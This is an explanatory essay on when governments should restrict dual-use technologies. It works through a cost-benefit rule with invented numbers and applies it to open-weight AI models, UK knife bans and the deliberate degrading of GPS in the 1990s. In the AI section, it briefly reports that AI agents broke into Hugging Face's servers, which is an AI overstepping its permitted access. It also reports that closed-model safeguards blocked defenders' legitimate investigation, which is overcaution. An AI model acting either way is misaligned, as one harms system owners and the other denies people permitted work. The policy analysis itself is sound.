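# When to Restrict a Dual-Use Technology: Marginal Risk, Mitigation and the Benefit of Open Access

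## The three questions and how they fit together

A dual-use technology has both legitimate and harmful uses. People use knives for cooking and as weapons, a satellite signal precise enough to land an aircraft can also steer a missile, and encryption software protects the messages of both banks and smugglers. Governments leave some of these technologies under open access, which means that anyone can obtain and use them without permission. They put others under restricted access, which allows only some people, uses or versions. Examples include licences, vetting of buyers, age limits and deliberately weakened public versions.

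A regulator choosing between open and restricted access can start from three questions. How much harm does open access add to the harm that would happen anyway? How much of that added harm remains after sellers, software vendors, police and others have acted against it? What would people lose if the government restricted access? With rough numbers for each answer, the regulator can decide by comparing the remaining added harm with the loss from restriction.

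### Dual-use goods, export controls and AI models

Lawyers often use "dual-use" more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military purposes. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the think tank CFG, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on which arms and dual-use goods to control. It also cites US rules on pathogen research, which use the term more broadly to cover work that might affect public health, crops or the environment as well as national security. The broader sense fits better here because much of the harm at issue comes from criminals rather than armies.

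Export controls are the main body of law for dual-use goods. An exporter must get a government licence before sending a listed item, or listed software or know-how, to certain foreign buyers. The American system dates from 1949, when the United States and its NATO allies wanted to keep critical technology from the Soviet military, according to CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*. The State Department now controls dedicated military technology through its Munitions List, while the Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items (Deloitte). The dual-use controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads as covering commercial AI. A licence requirement can also apply to people inside the country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes a US order of June 2026 that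 covered any foreign person, in the United States or outside it. The Wassenaar rules and the EU's 2021 regulation both leave a large gap by excluding software that is "generally available to the public", according to CFG, so a developer who publishes a program may take it outside the controls. Officials deciding whether a control is worth having also consider foreign availability, meaning whether the other side can already get an equivalent elsewhere.

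With AI models, the line between open and restricted access depends mostly on whether the public can get the weights, the billions of numbers that hold what a model has learned in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but people can use a closed model only through its developer's or a partner's service. In the podcast interview *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025), Brooks, a former head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, argues that this distinction matters more to governments than the disputed definition of "open source". The developer of a closed model can monitor accounts, cut off abusers and keep in place its safeguards against harmful use, such as trained refusals and filters. Users of an open-weight model can remove those safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that no one can recall the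 weights after release.

### Splitting up the harm

In a hypothetical case, a firm has written a program that scans a company's network for weak points. Administrators would use it to repair those points, and criminals would use it to break in. Criminals already carry out 200 damaging attacks a year with the tools they have, and each costs its victim $2 million. Analysts expect 260 attacks a year if the firm lets anyone download the program and nobody does anything in response.

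The 200 attacks are the baseline, the harm that would occur anyway with the tools and defences already available. The other 60 are the marginal risk, the harm that open access adds. The baseline is $400 million of damage a year and the marginal risk is $120 million. Criminals with access to the program do $520 million of damage a year in total, but that figure is no use for deciding whether to restrict the program, because restricting it would not prevent the other $400 million.

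The baseline is a forecast of how many attacks would happen without the program, not last year's count. If attacks were already rising and would have reached 230, open access adds 30 attacks rather than 60, and the marginal risk falls to $60 million. Much of the disagreement about any particular technology is about this baseline.

It also varies by type of attacker. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* ties the marginal risk of an open AI model to whether similar capabilities are already available and what resources the potential attackers have. A state such as China may already have powerful closed models of its own, while small groups may depend on what others release. In the invented case, the extra 60 attacks all come from criminals who could not have built a scanner, and none come from a foreign intelligence service that has its own. Whether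 a hostile state could use the technology is therefore a poor first question, because the answer is nearly always yes and reveals very little about H.

Supply-chain mitigation comes next. It means any measure that reduces the harm, taken by anyone between the maker and the victim. Brooks lists examples for AI in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Developers can remove dangerous material from training data, and companies that build products on a model can filter requests. Further along the chain, banks can block transactions, social media platforms can moderate content, security firms can fix vulnerabilities, and vendors of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control what they sell. Most of these people play no part in making the technology, so a regulator who looks only at the maker will miss them.

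Suppose that in the invented case software vendors patch the weak points, hosting companies shut down the attackers' servers, and banks freeze ransom payments. Together they stop 45 of the 60 extra attacks. The remaining 15 attacks, or $30 million a year, are the residual risk, which is the marginal risk left after supply-chain mitigation.

The 60 was a forecast of what would happen if nobody responded. A count of successful attacks taken a year after release already reflects the patches and frozen payments, so an analyst who took 75% off that count would be subtracting the same mitigation twice.

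The risk must be weighed against the benefit of open access, which is the value that would be lost if access were restricted. Suppose the scanning program is worth $50 million a year to its legitimate users when anyone can download it. Few restrictions would destroy all of that value. If administrators can get a licence in an afternoon by proving where they work, perhaps 80% of the value survives, and the loss is $10 million. If the licence takes months and small firms give up, perhaps 20% survives, and the loss is $40 million. The loss therefore depends as much on how the restriction is designed as on the technology.

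Some of what people lose is hard to value in money. Brooks includes the ability to inspect an open-weight model before relying on it, adapt it to a local task, and run it without sending private data to its developer. Defenders can also lose useful tools. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff used open-weight models in the investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had blocked the work.

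### The rule, with numbers

Restrict access when

**e × (1 − m) × H > L + K**

H is the marginal risk, meaning the yearly harm that open access adds, measured in money. Supply-chain mitigation stops a share m of that harm, so the residual risk is (1 − m) × H. A restriction would prevent a share e of the residual risk. On the right-hand side, L is the benefit lost each year, and K is the yearly cost of enforcement, which covers officials' time, inspections, and the paperwork that honest users have to file.

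In the invented case, H is $120 million and m is 0.75, which leaves $30 million of harm. The first calculation assumes a perfect restriction that costs nothing to enforce, so e is 1 and K is 0. The easy licence prevents the $30 million of harm and loses $10 million in benefit, so the government should restrict the program. The slow licence prevents the same harm but loses $40 million in benefit, so the government should leave the program open. The decisions differ only because the slow licence loses more of the program's benefit.

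Now suppose that half of the remaining attackers get the program anyway, so that e is 0.5.

| e | Value that licensing keeps | Harm prevented | Benefit lost (L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $30 million | $10 million | Restrict: net gain of $20 million |
| 1 | 20% | $30 million | $40 million | Leave open: restricting loses $10 million |
| 0.5 | 80% | $15 million | $10 million | Restrict: net gain of $5 million |
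| 0.5 | 20% | $15 million | $40 million | Leave open: restricting loses $25 million |

Both verdicts stand, but the easy licence's net gain has dropped from $20 million to $5 million, so enforcement costing more than $5 million would wipe it out. The leak also means fewer licences are worth having. A licence has to keep more than 40% of the program's value to pass when e is 1, but more than 70% when e is 0.5. A licence that keeps 60%, and so loses $20 million, therefore no longer passes.

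### How much a restriction prevents

The evidence on real restrictions suggests that e is usually well below 1. CISSM (2023), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed controls on chemical, biological and missile technology and judged that denying dual-use goods to determined governments had "slowed but rarely stopped" them, and had pushed some to develop the technology at home. A five-year delay still prevents five years of harm, so a sensible estimate of e would be high in the early years and then decline.

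Other countries can lower e without anyone breaking the law. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and AI, noted that if other countries able to build open-weight models do not restrict them too, the risks persist whatever the United States does. In the rule's terms, R Street's *Model Panic* raises a question about e for policymakers: does gating one provider control the capability itself, or only determine who can use it easily and who must find another way?

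An analyst can account for foreign equivalents in either the baseline or e, but not both. Suppose half of the 60 extra attacks would happen anyway because criminals could switch to a rival program already on sale abroad. The analyst can put those 30 attacks in the baseline, which cuts H to $60 million and leaves e at 1, or keep H at $120 million and set e at 0.5. Both methods give $15 million of prevented harm. Halving both H and e gives $7.5 million, which is wrong because it counts the same substitution twice. It is cleaner to put existing equivalents in the baseline and keep e for copying, theft, smuggling and rivals that appear later.

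L and e also tend to move together. A narrow restriction burdens honest users less, but it stops less misuse. NTIA noted that targeted limits on certain classes of AI model may be less burdensome than broad ones, but that badly scoped limits can miss important harms. Its example was sexual abuse imagery of children, which offenders make with models far smaller than the size threshold in the US definition of a dual-use model. A restriction can also burden honest users heavily and still stop little misuse. Nageswaran says in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world* that a ban on open-weight models would do this, because nearly all the users are honest and would lose access, while the wrongdoer already has a copy.

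### Why the order matters

Starting with marginal risk can save a regulator work, although the order of multiplication does not change the result. Since m and e are shares, the harm that a restriction prevents can never be larger than the residual risk, which can never be larger than H. If H is smaller than L + K, the regulator can stop without estimating how well banks freeze payments or how many smugglers get through.

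That early stop matters for technologies that look frightening. A tool can be used in thousands of crimes and still have a marginal risk close to zero, if the people who commit them have other tools that work about as well. A regulator who starts from total harm will want to restrict nearly everything, because very few technologies have a benefit larger than all the harm that people do with them.

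A large marginal risk can be cheap to mitigate. The leaky version of the easy licence, with e at 0.5, passed the rule with a net gain of $5 million. If the government could instead pay $3 million a year for faster patching and raise m from 0.75 to 0.9, the residual risk would fall from $30 million to $12 million, for a net gain of $15 million. Adding the licence would then fail the rule, because it would prevent only $6 million of harm and still cost $10 million. Doing both would bring a net gain of $11 million, $4 million less than patching alone. A regulator who tested the licence first would have approved it and might never have looked at patching.

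If no one could have got around the licence, it would have gained $20 million and done better than the patches. Mitigation is worth considering before restriction because it often burdens honest users little, but it is not always the better option.

### Where the test comes from

The formula is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with the harm split into parts. It describes what decisions about dual-use technology depend on, and it has no legal force.

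The closest published statement in words is probably Brooks's August 2025 article on AI in AI Frontiers. Brooks proposed that governments permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less costly means cannot mitigate. The proposal covers all three questions, since governments would decide what is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against benefits. Brooks had said much the same in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that May, calling for restriction to be "a last resort, not a first resort" and connecting the AI debate to unresolved arguments from the 1990s and earlier about government limits on useful software and research.

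Other sources use only parts of the test. Marginal risk was the central idea of a 2024 paper in *Science* on open AI models, and co-author Rishi Bommasani discussed it with Tech Brew (2024). NTIA advised the US government to keep the option of restricting future model weights if the risks "sufficiently outweigh the benefits". That comparison does not explicitly include mitigation by others.

Brooks puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict, and would also ask for a minimum level of confidence in the evidence. The formula has neither requirement. Under it, a guessed $30 million counts as much as a well-documented $30 million, and restriction is justified as soon as the left-hand side is a dollar larger than the right. Someone who shares Brooks's caution could require the left-hand side to be, say, twice the right. The easy licence would pass that stricter test at e = 1, with $30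 million against $10 million, but fail it at e = 0.5. Brooks does accept restriction for technology that its makers designed for unlawful misuse, or that has no other plausible use. The formula gives the same result, because L is then close to zero and preventing even a modest amount of harm is enough.

### Harms that come all at once

H is a yearly average, so a 1% yearly chance of a $12 billion disaster has the same H, $120 million, as the 60 extra attacks. But vendors can study the first few attacks and patch against the rest, while a single disaster may give them nothing to learn from until it has happened. So m can be much lower for the disaster, even though H is the same. This is why Nageswaran draws the line at biology: defenders can block a computer virus and patch against it, but they can't do the same with a pathogen that has got loose.

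*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a rival rule based entirely on timing. It advises people worried about AI to push for action in advance only where waiting for the first small harm would be too late. It argues that governments overreact after a disaster and resent preparing for one, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers that give no warning. On this view, campaigning about criminal hacking can wait, because the damage from early cases would bring regulation soon enough, but campaigning about a takeover by a superintelligent AI cannot. This is advice on using political influence more than a theory of good regulation, but it highlights a point the formula leaves implicit, that all its quantities change with time.

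Mitigation often improves over time. Porteous and Kaplan (2026), in *GPS and the Limits of Control*, conclude from the history of satellite navigation that a restriction can be useful while a technology is new, because it gives the government time to build a better defence. In the formula, mitigation (m) rises over the years until the restriction does more harm than good, and the government can lift it.

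The share of harm that a restriction prevents tends to move in the opposite direction, and for anything people can copy it may fall sharply on the day of release. In the invented case, a licence that began before release might keep the program from every remaining attacker and prevent $30 million of harm a year. If the government waits until criminals have copies, the share prevented, e, might be 0.1, and the same licence would prevent $3 million a year while still costing honest users $10 million.

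## Knives: open sale, with some types and uses banned

Any adult in England and Wales can buy a kitchen knife without a licence. Parliament has banned certain designs, barred sales to under-18s, and made it a crime to carry a blade in public without a good reason. Knives are a good first case for the decision rule because almost every home already contains a substitute for any design Parliament might ban, and official statistics show which kinds of knife people kill with.

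### What the law restricts

A 1959 Act prohibits flick knives and gravity knives, whose blades spring or drop out of the handle. Most other bans are made under section 141 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, which lets ministers add weapons to a prohibited list. By 2023 the list had twenty entries, including butterfly knives and push daggers, according to the Home Office's *Knife Crime Legislation* (2023).

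In 2016 ministers banned "zombie knives", defined as having a plain edge, a serrated edge and words or images suggesting violence. Some sellers got round the ban by removing the images, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons)* (2024). A wider ban, in force since September 2024, is based on shape and covers "zombie-style" knives and machetes with a blade over eight inches, a plain cutting edge and a sharp point, plus features such as serrations, spikes or holes.

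Ninja swords joined the list in August 2025. The definition covers blades of 14 to 24 inches with an angled tip, but ministers described the tip incorrectly. Their order required the cutting edge at the tip to be within 5% of the blade's width, when they had meant to allow an edge up to 105% longer than the width. The original wording would have missed a 45-degree tip on a blade with parallel sides, because that tip's edge is about 41% longer than the blade's width. The *Draft Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) (Amendment) (England and Wales) Order* (2026), in Parliament's official record, Hansard, shows a committee approving the correction in July 2026. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the mistake had not changed the outcome of any case.

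The Offensive Weapons Act 2019 stopped online sellers sending bladed products to a home address without checking the buyer's age, and it updated the definition of a flick knife, as Housewares News' *Offensive Weapons Act receives Royal Assent* reported. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further. Buyers must show photographic ID at the point of sale and on delivery, retailers must report bulk purchases, and technology executives face personal liability for illegal knife content on their platforms, with fines of up to £70,000 per offence, according to the UK government. Police also gain a power to seize blades they find on private property, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet sets out.

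Carrying a blade in public without good reason already brings up to four years in prison, whatever the design.

### Which knives people kill with

In June 2025 a Home Office minister gave the House of Lords a breakdown of the 262 killings with sharp instruments in the year to March 2024, which appears in Hansard's *Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) (Amendment, Surrender and Compensation)* (2025).

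| Weapon | People killed, 2023–24 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | 109 | Open sale to adults |
| Other knives | 48 | Depends on design |
| Machete | 18 | Legal as a tool; zombie-style designs banned in 2024 |
| "Rambo-style" military knife | 13 | Depends on design |
| Flick knife | 6 | Banned since 1959 |
| Hunting knife | 5 | Depends on design |
| Zombie knife | 4 | Banned in 2016, more widely in 2024 |
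| Axe or other sharp instrument | 5 | Depends on design |
| Not in the minister's list | 54 | Mostly unidentified weapons |

The last row is the total minus the minister's figures. The BBC's *Majority of teen homicide victims killed by blade, says ONS* put unidentified instruments at 17% of the 262, which would account for about 45 of the 54.

More people were killed that year with flick knives, which Parliament had banned 65 years earlier, than with zombie knives. Old stock, smuggled stock and homemade copies of a durable object can stay in circulation for a very long time after a ban.

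The ONS, the national statistics office, counted 205 killings with sharp instruments in the year to March 2025, down from a revised 261 the year before. Kitchen knives were still by far the most common weapon, accounting for 95 of the killings, down from 107. More than half of that year's homicides by any method took place in or around homes or other residential settings.

### Why a ban on one more design can pass the test

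The marginal risk of selling zombie knives is limited to cases where the attacker would not have carried a different knife, or would have done less damage with one. Most of the killers in the four zombie-knife deaths could have picked up another blade, and any deaths they would have caused with it belong in the baseline. In *The Criminal Justice Act* (2016), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's cost estimates, told the Home Office to acknowledge that buyers might respond to the first zombie-knife ban by switching to other knives.

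The Home Office's *Prohibiting ninja swords* (2024) warned that overall knife crime could stay the same if people bought legal knives instead, and that manufacturers might alter their designs just enough to comply. It gave no estimate of how many offences the ban would prevent, citing a lack of evidence, and instead calculated how many the ban would need to prevent to cover its costs.

Those costs are small, with a central estimate of £0.97 million over ten years: £0.68 million to run a surrender scheme and compensate owners, £0.21 million in lost sales, and £0.08 million for courts, legal aid and probation. The lost sales are L in the decision rule, and the rest is K. Preventing one homicide, 63 violent offences with injury or 79 robberies over the ten years would be enough to cover the total.

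The ministry put swords at 1.6% of killings with sharp instruments and guessed that half of those swords were ninja swords. At the latest year's rate of 205 killings with sharp instruments, that gives about 16 ninja-sword deaths in ten years. The ban would pay for itself if it prevented one of them, even if the other 15 killers found another weapon and killed anyway.

This is why governments ban designs with little ordinary use even when the marginal risk is tiny. The ministry estimated that about 600 ninja swords are sold each year at around £40 each, and the order exempts antiques, handmade swords and martial arts practice. The estimate of L is crude because it counts retailers' full revenue rather than their lost profit, a flaw the committee pointed out in 2016, and leaves out collectors' losses. But if the ban prevented even two or three deaths, L would have to be many times larger to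 change the conclusion.

Machetes are a harder case because people use them for farming, clearing land and camping. In a 2023 consultation, 63% of respondents opposed the proposed ban on certain machetes out of concern for people who use them as tools, even though it covered only large knives that seemed designed to look menacing and had no practical purpose. The Home Office went ahead, arguing that most people who use machetes as tools could continue to do so, and that anyone with an honest use for a banned blade could find a suitable replacement. But if farmers can easily replace a banned knife, attackers can too. Easy replacement makes both L and H small, so the case for the ban depends on attackers caring more about the menacing look than farmers do.

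### Are the bans symbolic?

Critics say the bans mainly let politicians appear to be acting. When the last government proposed a ban on zombie-style knives, Sarah Jones, then in opposition, supported it but called it "a smokescreen" for a poor record on knife crime. In the Lords debate on ninja swords, Lord Davies, for the opposition, also supported the ban but warned that "those intent on violence will find other means". In the same debate, Lady Doocey said enthusiasts were already boasting online that blades longer than 24 inches would stay legal. The minister replied that crime with longer swords was extremely rare.

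The best reply to the critics is that some buyers want a particular kind of knife. The committee's 2016 opinion noted that zombie knives often appeared in videos made by gangs. In 2024 the Home Office said that availability, looks and low cost had made zombie-style designs one of the weapons of choice for "youths with criminal intentions". If a teenager carries a knife because it looks frightening on camera, a bread knife is a poor substitute, and a ban might lead him to carry nothing. This evidence comes from police advice, though, and the Home Office says only that the features "seem to appeal" to offenders.

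A survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, quoted in the Home Office's *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), suggests instead that some carry weapons out of fear. Among those who had carried a weapon, 40% had been victims of serious violence, compared with 3.3% of those who had never carried one. Someone who carries a knife out of fear will probably settle for a kitchen knife. The effect of the bans therefore depends on how common each motive is.

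The ban on zombie-style knives took effect halfway through the year to March 2025, and it cannot explain most of that year's fall in killings with sharp instruments. Those killings fell by 56. Zombie knives and machetes together killed 22 people in the previous year, so preventing all such deaths for half a year would have saved about 11 lives. Some weapons that police recorded under other headings may also have met the new legal definition, which would raise that estimate somewhat. Victims aged 13 to 19 accounted for 32 of the 56, which is consistent with the ban having kept knives from young buyers.

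Hospital figures fit the theory less well. Between the year to June 2024 and the year to September 2025, admissions for stabbings fell by 11% among both under-25s and older people. A ban that worked mainly by denying young people a status symbol should have reduced injuries more among the young, assuming most of their victims are about their own age. Neither comparison has a control group, and ONS warns that homicide numbers are small enough to fluctuate from year to year.

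The Home Office does not routinely collect information on the type of knife used in non-fatal offences, according to an answer it gave in Parliament, published by Parallel Parliament. It planned to monitor the 2024 ban through feedback from police and trading standards officers and through prosecution statistics. Those will show whether people obey the ban, but not whether attackers switched to other knives.

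### Controlling carrying instead of ownership

The carrying offence avoids the substitution problem, because an attacker who swaps a ninja sword for a bread knife still breaks the law when he takes it into the street. Honest people rarely need to carry a large knife in public, and those who do, such as a chef travelling to work, have a good reason. The offence can therefore cover every kind of knife while keeping L small, which no ban on ownership could do.

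These bans do nothing about a killer who takes a knife from the drawer at home. On the street, enforcement depends on police finding the knife, and they recorded 28,596 possession offences in the year to September 2025. Searches can also harm innocent people. Black people are 3.8 times as likely as white people to be searched, and in one national survey half of the 101 children who had been searched said they trusted the police less afterwards. The Home Office hopes to target searches more precisely. Its analysts divided the country into nearly 1.5 million hexagons and found all of a year's recorded knife crime in fewer than 2.5% of them.

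Parliament has now shifted the law's focus further from the knife itself to its use. Section 28 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing a blade or offensive weapon with intent to use unlawful violence, to make someone fear such violence, or to cause serious damage to property. The offence applies whether or not the knife itself is legal, and carries a maximum sentence of seven years. The section did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent.

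### Sellers, couriers and surrender schemes

Age limits work only if shops and parcel carriers apply them. In 2022 two 16-year-olds killed Ronan Kanda, also 16, in Wolverhampton with a ninja sword and a machete that they should not have been able to buy. According to an opposition speaker in the July 2026 debate, the killers had used fake ID to order a weapon online and collected it from a post office the same day. The second ID check, on delivery, is meant to prevent such purchases. It will not stop a friend or older brother from buying the knife. Resellers on social media may also ignore the rules, so retailers must now report bulk orders.

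Surrender schemes are meant to reduce the number of weapons that people already own. In the month before the zombie-style ban, people handed in 47,795 weapons and claimed £685,996 in compensation, about £14 for each compensated weapon, according to a Home Office statement. Machetes and zombie knives killed 22 people the year before, so almost all of the surrendered weapons would never have killed anyone. Retailers could also claim, and surrendering a shop's stock doesn't take knives off the street. The 2025 scheme added anonymous surrender bins and a van, partly because youth workers thought that requests for personal details had put people off. The schemes are cheap, but their effect on violence is unknown.

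The most promising figures are for alternatives to prosecuting children whom police catch offending. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that reviews research on youth violence, finds that handling a case informally, without a conviction, reduces reoffending by 30% on average. Formal diversion before court, which can leave a criminal record, reduces it by 14%. These averages cover young offenders in general, so the effect on knife carriers could differ.

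### Reaching the kitchen knife

In December 2025 the government proposed licences for everyone who sells or imports knives, online or in shops. Scotland already licenses dealers in non-domestic knives, but the Home Office's *Knife licensing consultation* (2025) rejected that limit because kitchen knives are used in the most killings. Licensing would let police check sellers' backgrounds and trace weapons. Buyers would keep nearly all the benefit of open sale, though they would probably pay slightly more.

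The consultation supports the idea with American research linking state licensing and inspection of gun dealers to lower homicide rates. This is an association between states, and it transfers badly to knives, because someone who cannot buy a knife can take one from a kitchen, while guns have no such close substitute. Jones said in July 2026 that ministers were still working through the idea.

Some campaigners want manufacturers to round off the tips of knives. A rounded knife still chops and slices, so cooks would lose little, but it is much worse for stabbing. The change would prevent almost no harm at first, because the pointed knives already in people's homes would last for years, but it would prevent a larger share as those knives wore out.

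## Precise GPS: a deliberately weakened public signal, ended in 2000

For most of the 1990s, the United States made its satellite navigation system less accurate for the public in order to limit the harm a few users could do. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of military satellites that broadcast free signals to anyone with a receiver. The Pentagon feared that enemies would use GPS to steer missiles, so it added errors to the public signal that only authorised users could remove, a policy it called Selective Availability. Because the Pentagon ran every GPS satellite, the errors reached every receiver in the world at once.

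### How the Pentagon degraded the signal

A GPS receiver measures how long a radio signal takes to arrive from each satellite, then multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. It needs the time the signal left and the satellite's position at that moment, and each satellite broadcasts both. Radio waves travel 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so an error of 100 nanoseconds in the broadcast time makes the calculated distance wrong by 30 metres.

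The Pentagon made the satellites' clocks waver, which engineers call dithering, and falsified the data on their orbits. The errors looked random but followed a code that authorised receivers could use to subtract them. The errors also varied in a way that stopped people from quickly averaging them out, according to a US government briefing note, *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*.

Porteous and Kaplan put the horizontal accuracy of the public service at 101.2 metres and that of the military service at 16.4 metres. Without the added errors, the two would have been similarly accurate. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the think tank RAND for the White House, put the accuracy of the undegraded public signal at 20 to 30 metres in theory and sometimes about 5 metres in practice.

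The Pentagon switched the errors on in March 1990 but had to switch them off that September, before the Gulf War. It had only 550 portable military receivers available and hurriedly bought more than 10,000 commercial ones, which the errors would have made less accurate. It restored the errors in July 1991, then removed them for the 1994 operation in Haiti. *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (McLaughlin, 1997), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, argues that the Pentagon dropped this protection just when troops were most likely to need it because planners thought neither opponent could use GPS against them.

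### What an accurate signal would have added

The marginal risk here is the extra damage an enemy could do with an accurate signal rather than a degraded one. Pace and colleagues came close to calculating it, starting with the Scud, a common ballistic missile that lands within 730 metres of its target half the time. GPS guidance would improve the missile's accuracy by about 20%, but an accurate signal would help little more than a degraded one, because most of the remaining error comes from imprecise engine shutoff and the missile's fall back through the atmosphere.

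They also modelled a more advanced missile with a range of 600 kilometres. Half of these missiles would land within 600 metres of the target without GPS, within about 215 metres with the degraded signal, and within about 160 metres with the accurate one. So an enemy could get seven-eighths of the improvement from the degraded signal, which the Pentagon had already made public.

Cruise missiles worried them more. These fly like aircraft, and the instruments that track their motion become less accurate during flight. With about the best instruments a poorer country could legally buy, a missile's position estimate would be less accurate than degraded GPS after only two minutes. The basic signal therefore made long-range cruise missiles practical for countries that could not have built them before. The extra accuracy of precise GPS mattered mainly against a small target such as a single building,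 and only if the attacker already knew the building's coordinates to within a few metres. Accuracy of 100 metres was enough for attacks on ports, airfields and warehouses, and usually for any missile carrying a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead.

Pace and colleagues judged the threat from hostile use of GPS "minor at present", though it might grow. Most of the threat came from the public signal existing at all, and the United States did not intend to withdraw it.

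### How correction stations undid the errors

Users soon found a way round the restriction. In differential GPS, an operator puts a receiver at a point that surveyors have located exactly. The receiver compares its GPS position with its true position, calculates the error in each satellite's signal, and broadcasts corrections. Other receivers in the area have nearly the same errors, so they can subtract them. This removes natural errors as well as the deliberate ones, so a corrected receiver can be more accurate than an uncorrected one using an undegraded signal.

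Surveyors were using the technique by the late 1980s. By 1994 one American company was selling corrections by satellite that it said were accurate to about 40 centimetres. Government agencies were also paying to remove errors that another part of the government was adding to the signal. The Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract in 1995 for a system covering the whole country, and the US Coast Guard declared its own network for harbours operational in January 1996.

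The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) rejected the Pentagon's defence of the weakened signal. Officials had argued that an enemy would be much more likely to use the uncorrected signal than to correct it, and that American forces could find and jam or destroy local correction stations. The Council's committee replied that anyone able to build GPS-guided weapons could also run a correction station and make it hard to detect. Russia's rival system, GLONASS, was broadcasting an undegraded signal in any case.

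Transmitters in neutral countries were another problem, because bombing one could widen a war. Pace and colleagues simulated 13 low-power transmitters in north-east Asia and found that at night their signals could carry much further than a designer would plan for. Pace and colleagues also thought hostile weapons using GPS corrections could appear within 12 to 18 months.

In the decision rule, correction stations lower e, the share of the harm that a restriction prevents, and the restriction was partly responsible for these stations. McLaughlin called Selective Availability the driving force behind differential GPS, and Pace and colleagues thought it might have pushed some users towards corrections. If so, the Pentagon helped spread a technology more useful to a missile designer than the signal it was withholding. The effect was probably limited, since pilots landing in fog and ships entering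 harbours needed accuracy of a few metres or better and would have wanted corrections anyway.

### What the errors cost honest users

The main estimate of the lost benefit came from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. It forecast that the market for GPS receivers and systems from 1994 to 2004 would total $42 billion if the restriction stayed and $64 billion if it were lifted, a difference of about $2.2 billion a year. The National Research Council published the analysis with charts for North America only.

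Like the Home Office's costing of the ninja sword ban, this counts sales rather than what buyers gain from the product. Pace and colleagues also called the restriction's effect on commercial growth "unclear", because falling prices drove the market more than accuracy did, and customers who needed precision could already buy corrections. The world market had grown to about $8 billion a year by 2000 with the deliberate errors still in the signal, which gives their doubt some support.

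The deliberate errors harmed ordinary users who had no corrections. Car navigation could be off by a block or two, and could not tell which of two parallel highways a driver was on. An ambulance crew might not know which side of a divided road to approach. The US Commerce Department's estimate that GPS has brought the American economy $1.4 trillion does not show how large this loss was, because it covers all uses of GPS, including those that worked well despite the errors.

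### Regional denial

The alternative was to leave the signal accurate everywhere and block it only where there was fighting. GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out. The military code was broadcast on the public code's frequency and on a second one. The National Research Council's committee proposed that American forces jam the public frequency in a war zone and navigate by the other.

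Jamming the public code could leave American troops without GPS too, because military receivers relied on that code to get started. The military code takes a week to repeat, leaving about 6 trillion possible positions to search, so a receiver first locked on to the short public code and used it to find its place in the long one. The committee thought that receivers able to lock on to the military code directly were already feasible, and that the armed forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

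Jamming could stop much more than Selective Availability could. Forces can jam the degraded signal, which gave missiles most of their improvement, as well as corrections and GLONASS. Only civilians near the fighting lose the signal. At a briefing on 1 May 2000, Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defence responsible, said that if American forces denied the signal in the Balkans, someone in Berlin or Athens would not notice (White House, *Press Briefing*, 2000).

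Jamming has weaknesses that Selective Availability did not have. Jammers protect only places where someone has set them up and switched them on, so they do little against a surprise attack on an ally before American forces arrive. Other people can use jammers too. McLaughlin described a manufacturer's demonstration in 1994 of two homemade jammers barely bigger than cigarette packets, which the presenter claimed could block every civilian receiver within ten miles.

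The Pentagon later developed a new military signal, M-Code, which puts its power on either side of the public frequency so that American forces can jam the public signal and keep using their own. Its ground control system had cost $6.3 billion by the time the Space Force cancelled that system in April 2026. Regional denial was therefore expensive, although much of the spending on military GPS also protects American receivers against enemy jamming.

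### An end date and a condition

Congress and the president both tied the end of Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in the public signal, to a replacement. Section 279 of a defence authorization bill, reprinted by UNOLS, an association of oceanographic laboratories, in its *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless it gave Congress a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians. The plan had to include a date by which the new capability could be working.

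President Clinton went further in a directive of March 1996, summarised in the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996). The government intended to end the errors within a decade, leaving the armed forces time to prepare. The Pentagon had to develop ways of preventing hostile use of GPS, and from 2000 the president would decide every year whether to keep the errors.

Money asked the military's joint staff for a plan in December 1998. The staff reported in February 2000, shortly after a final test of regional denial succeeded, and recommended setting the errors to zero. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced on 1 May that the errors would stop at midnight, six years ahead of the deadline. He cited threat assessments that found the change would have "minimal impact on national security", and the demonstrated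 ability to deny the signal regionally.

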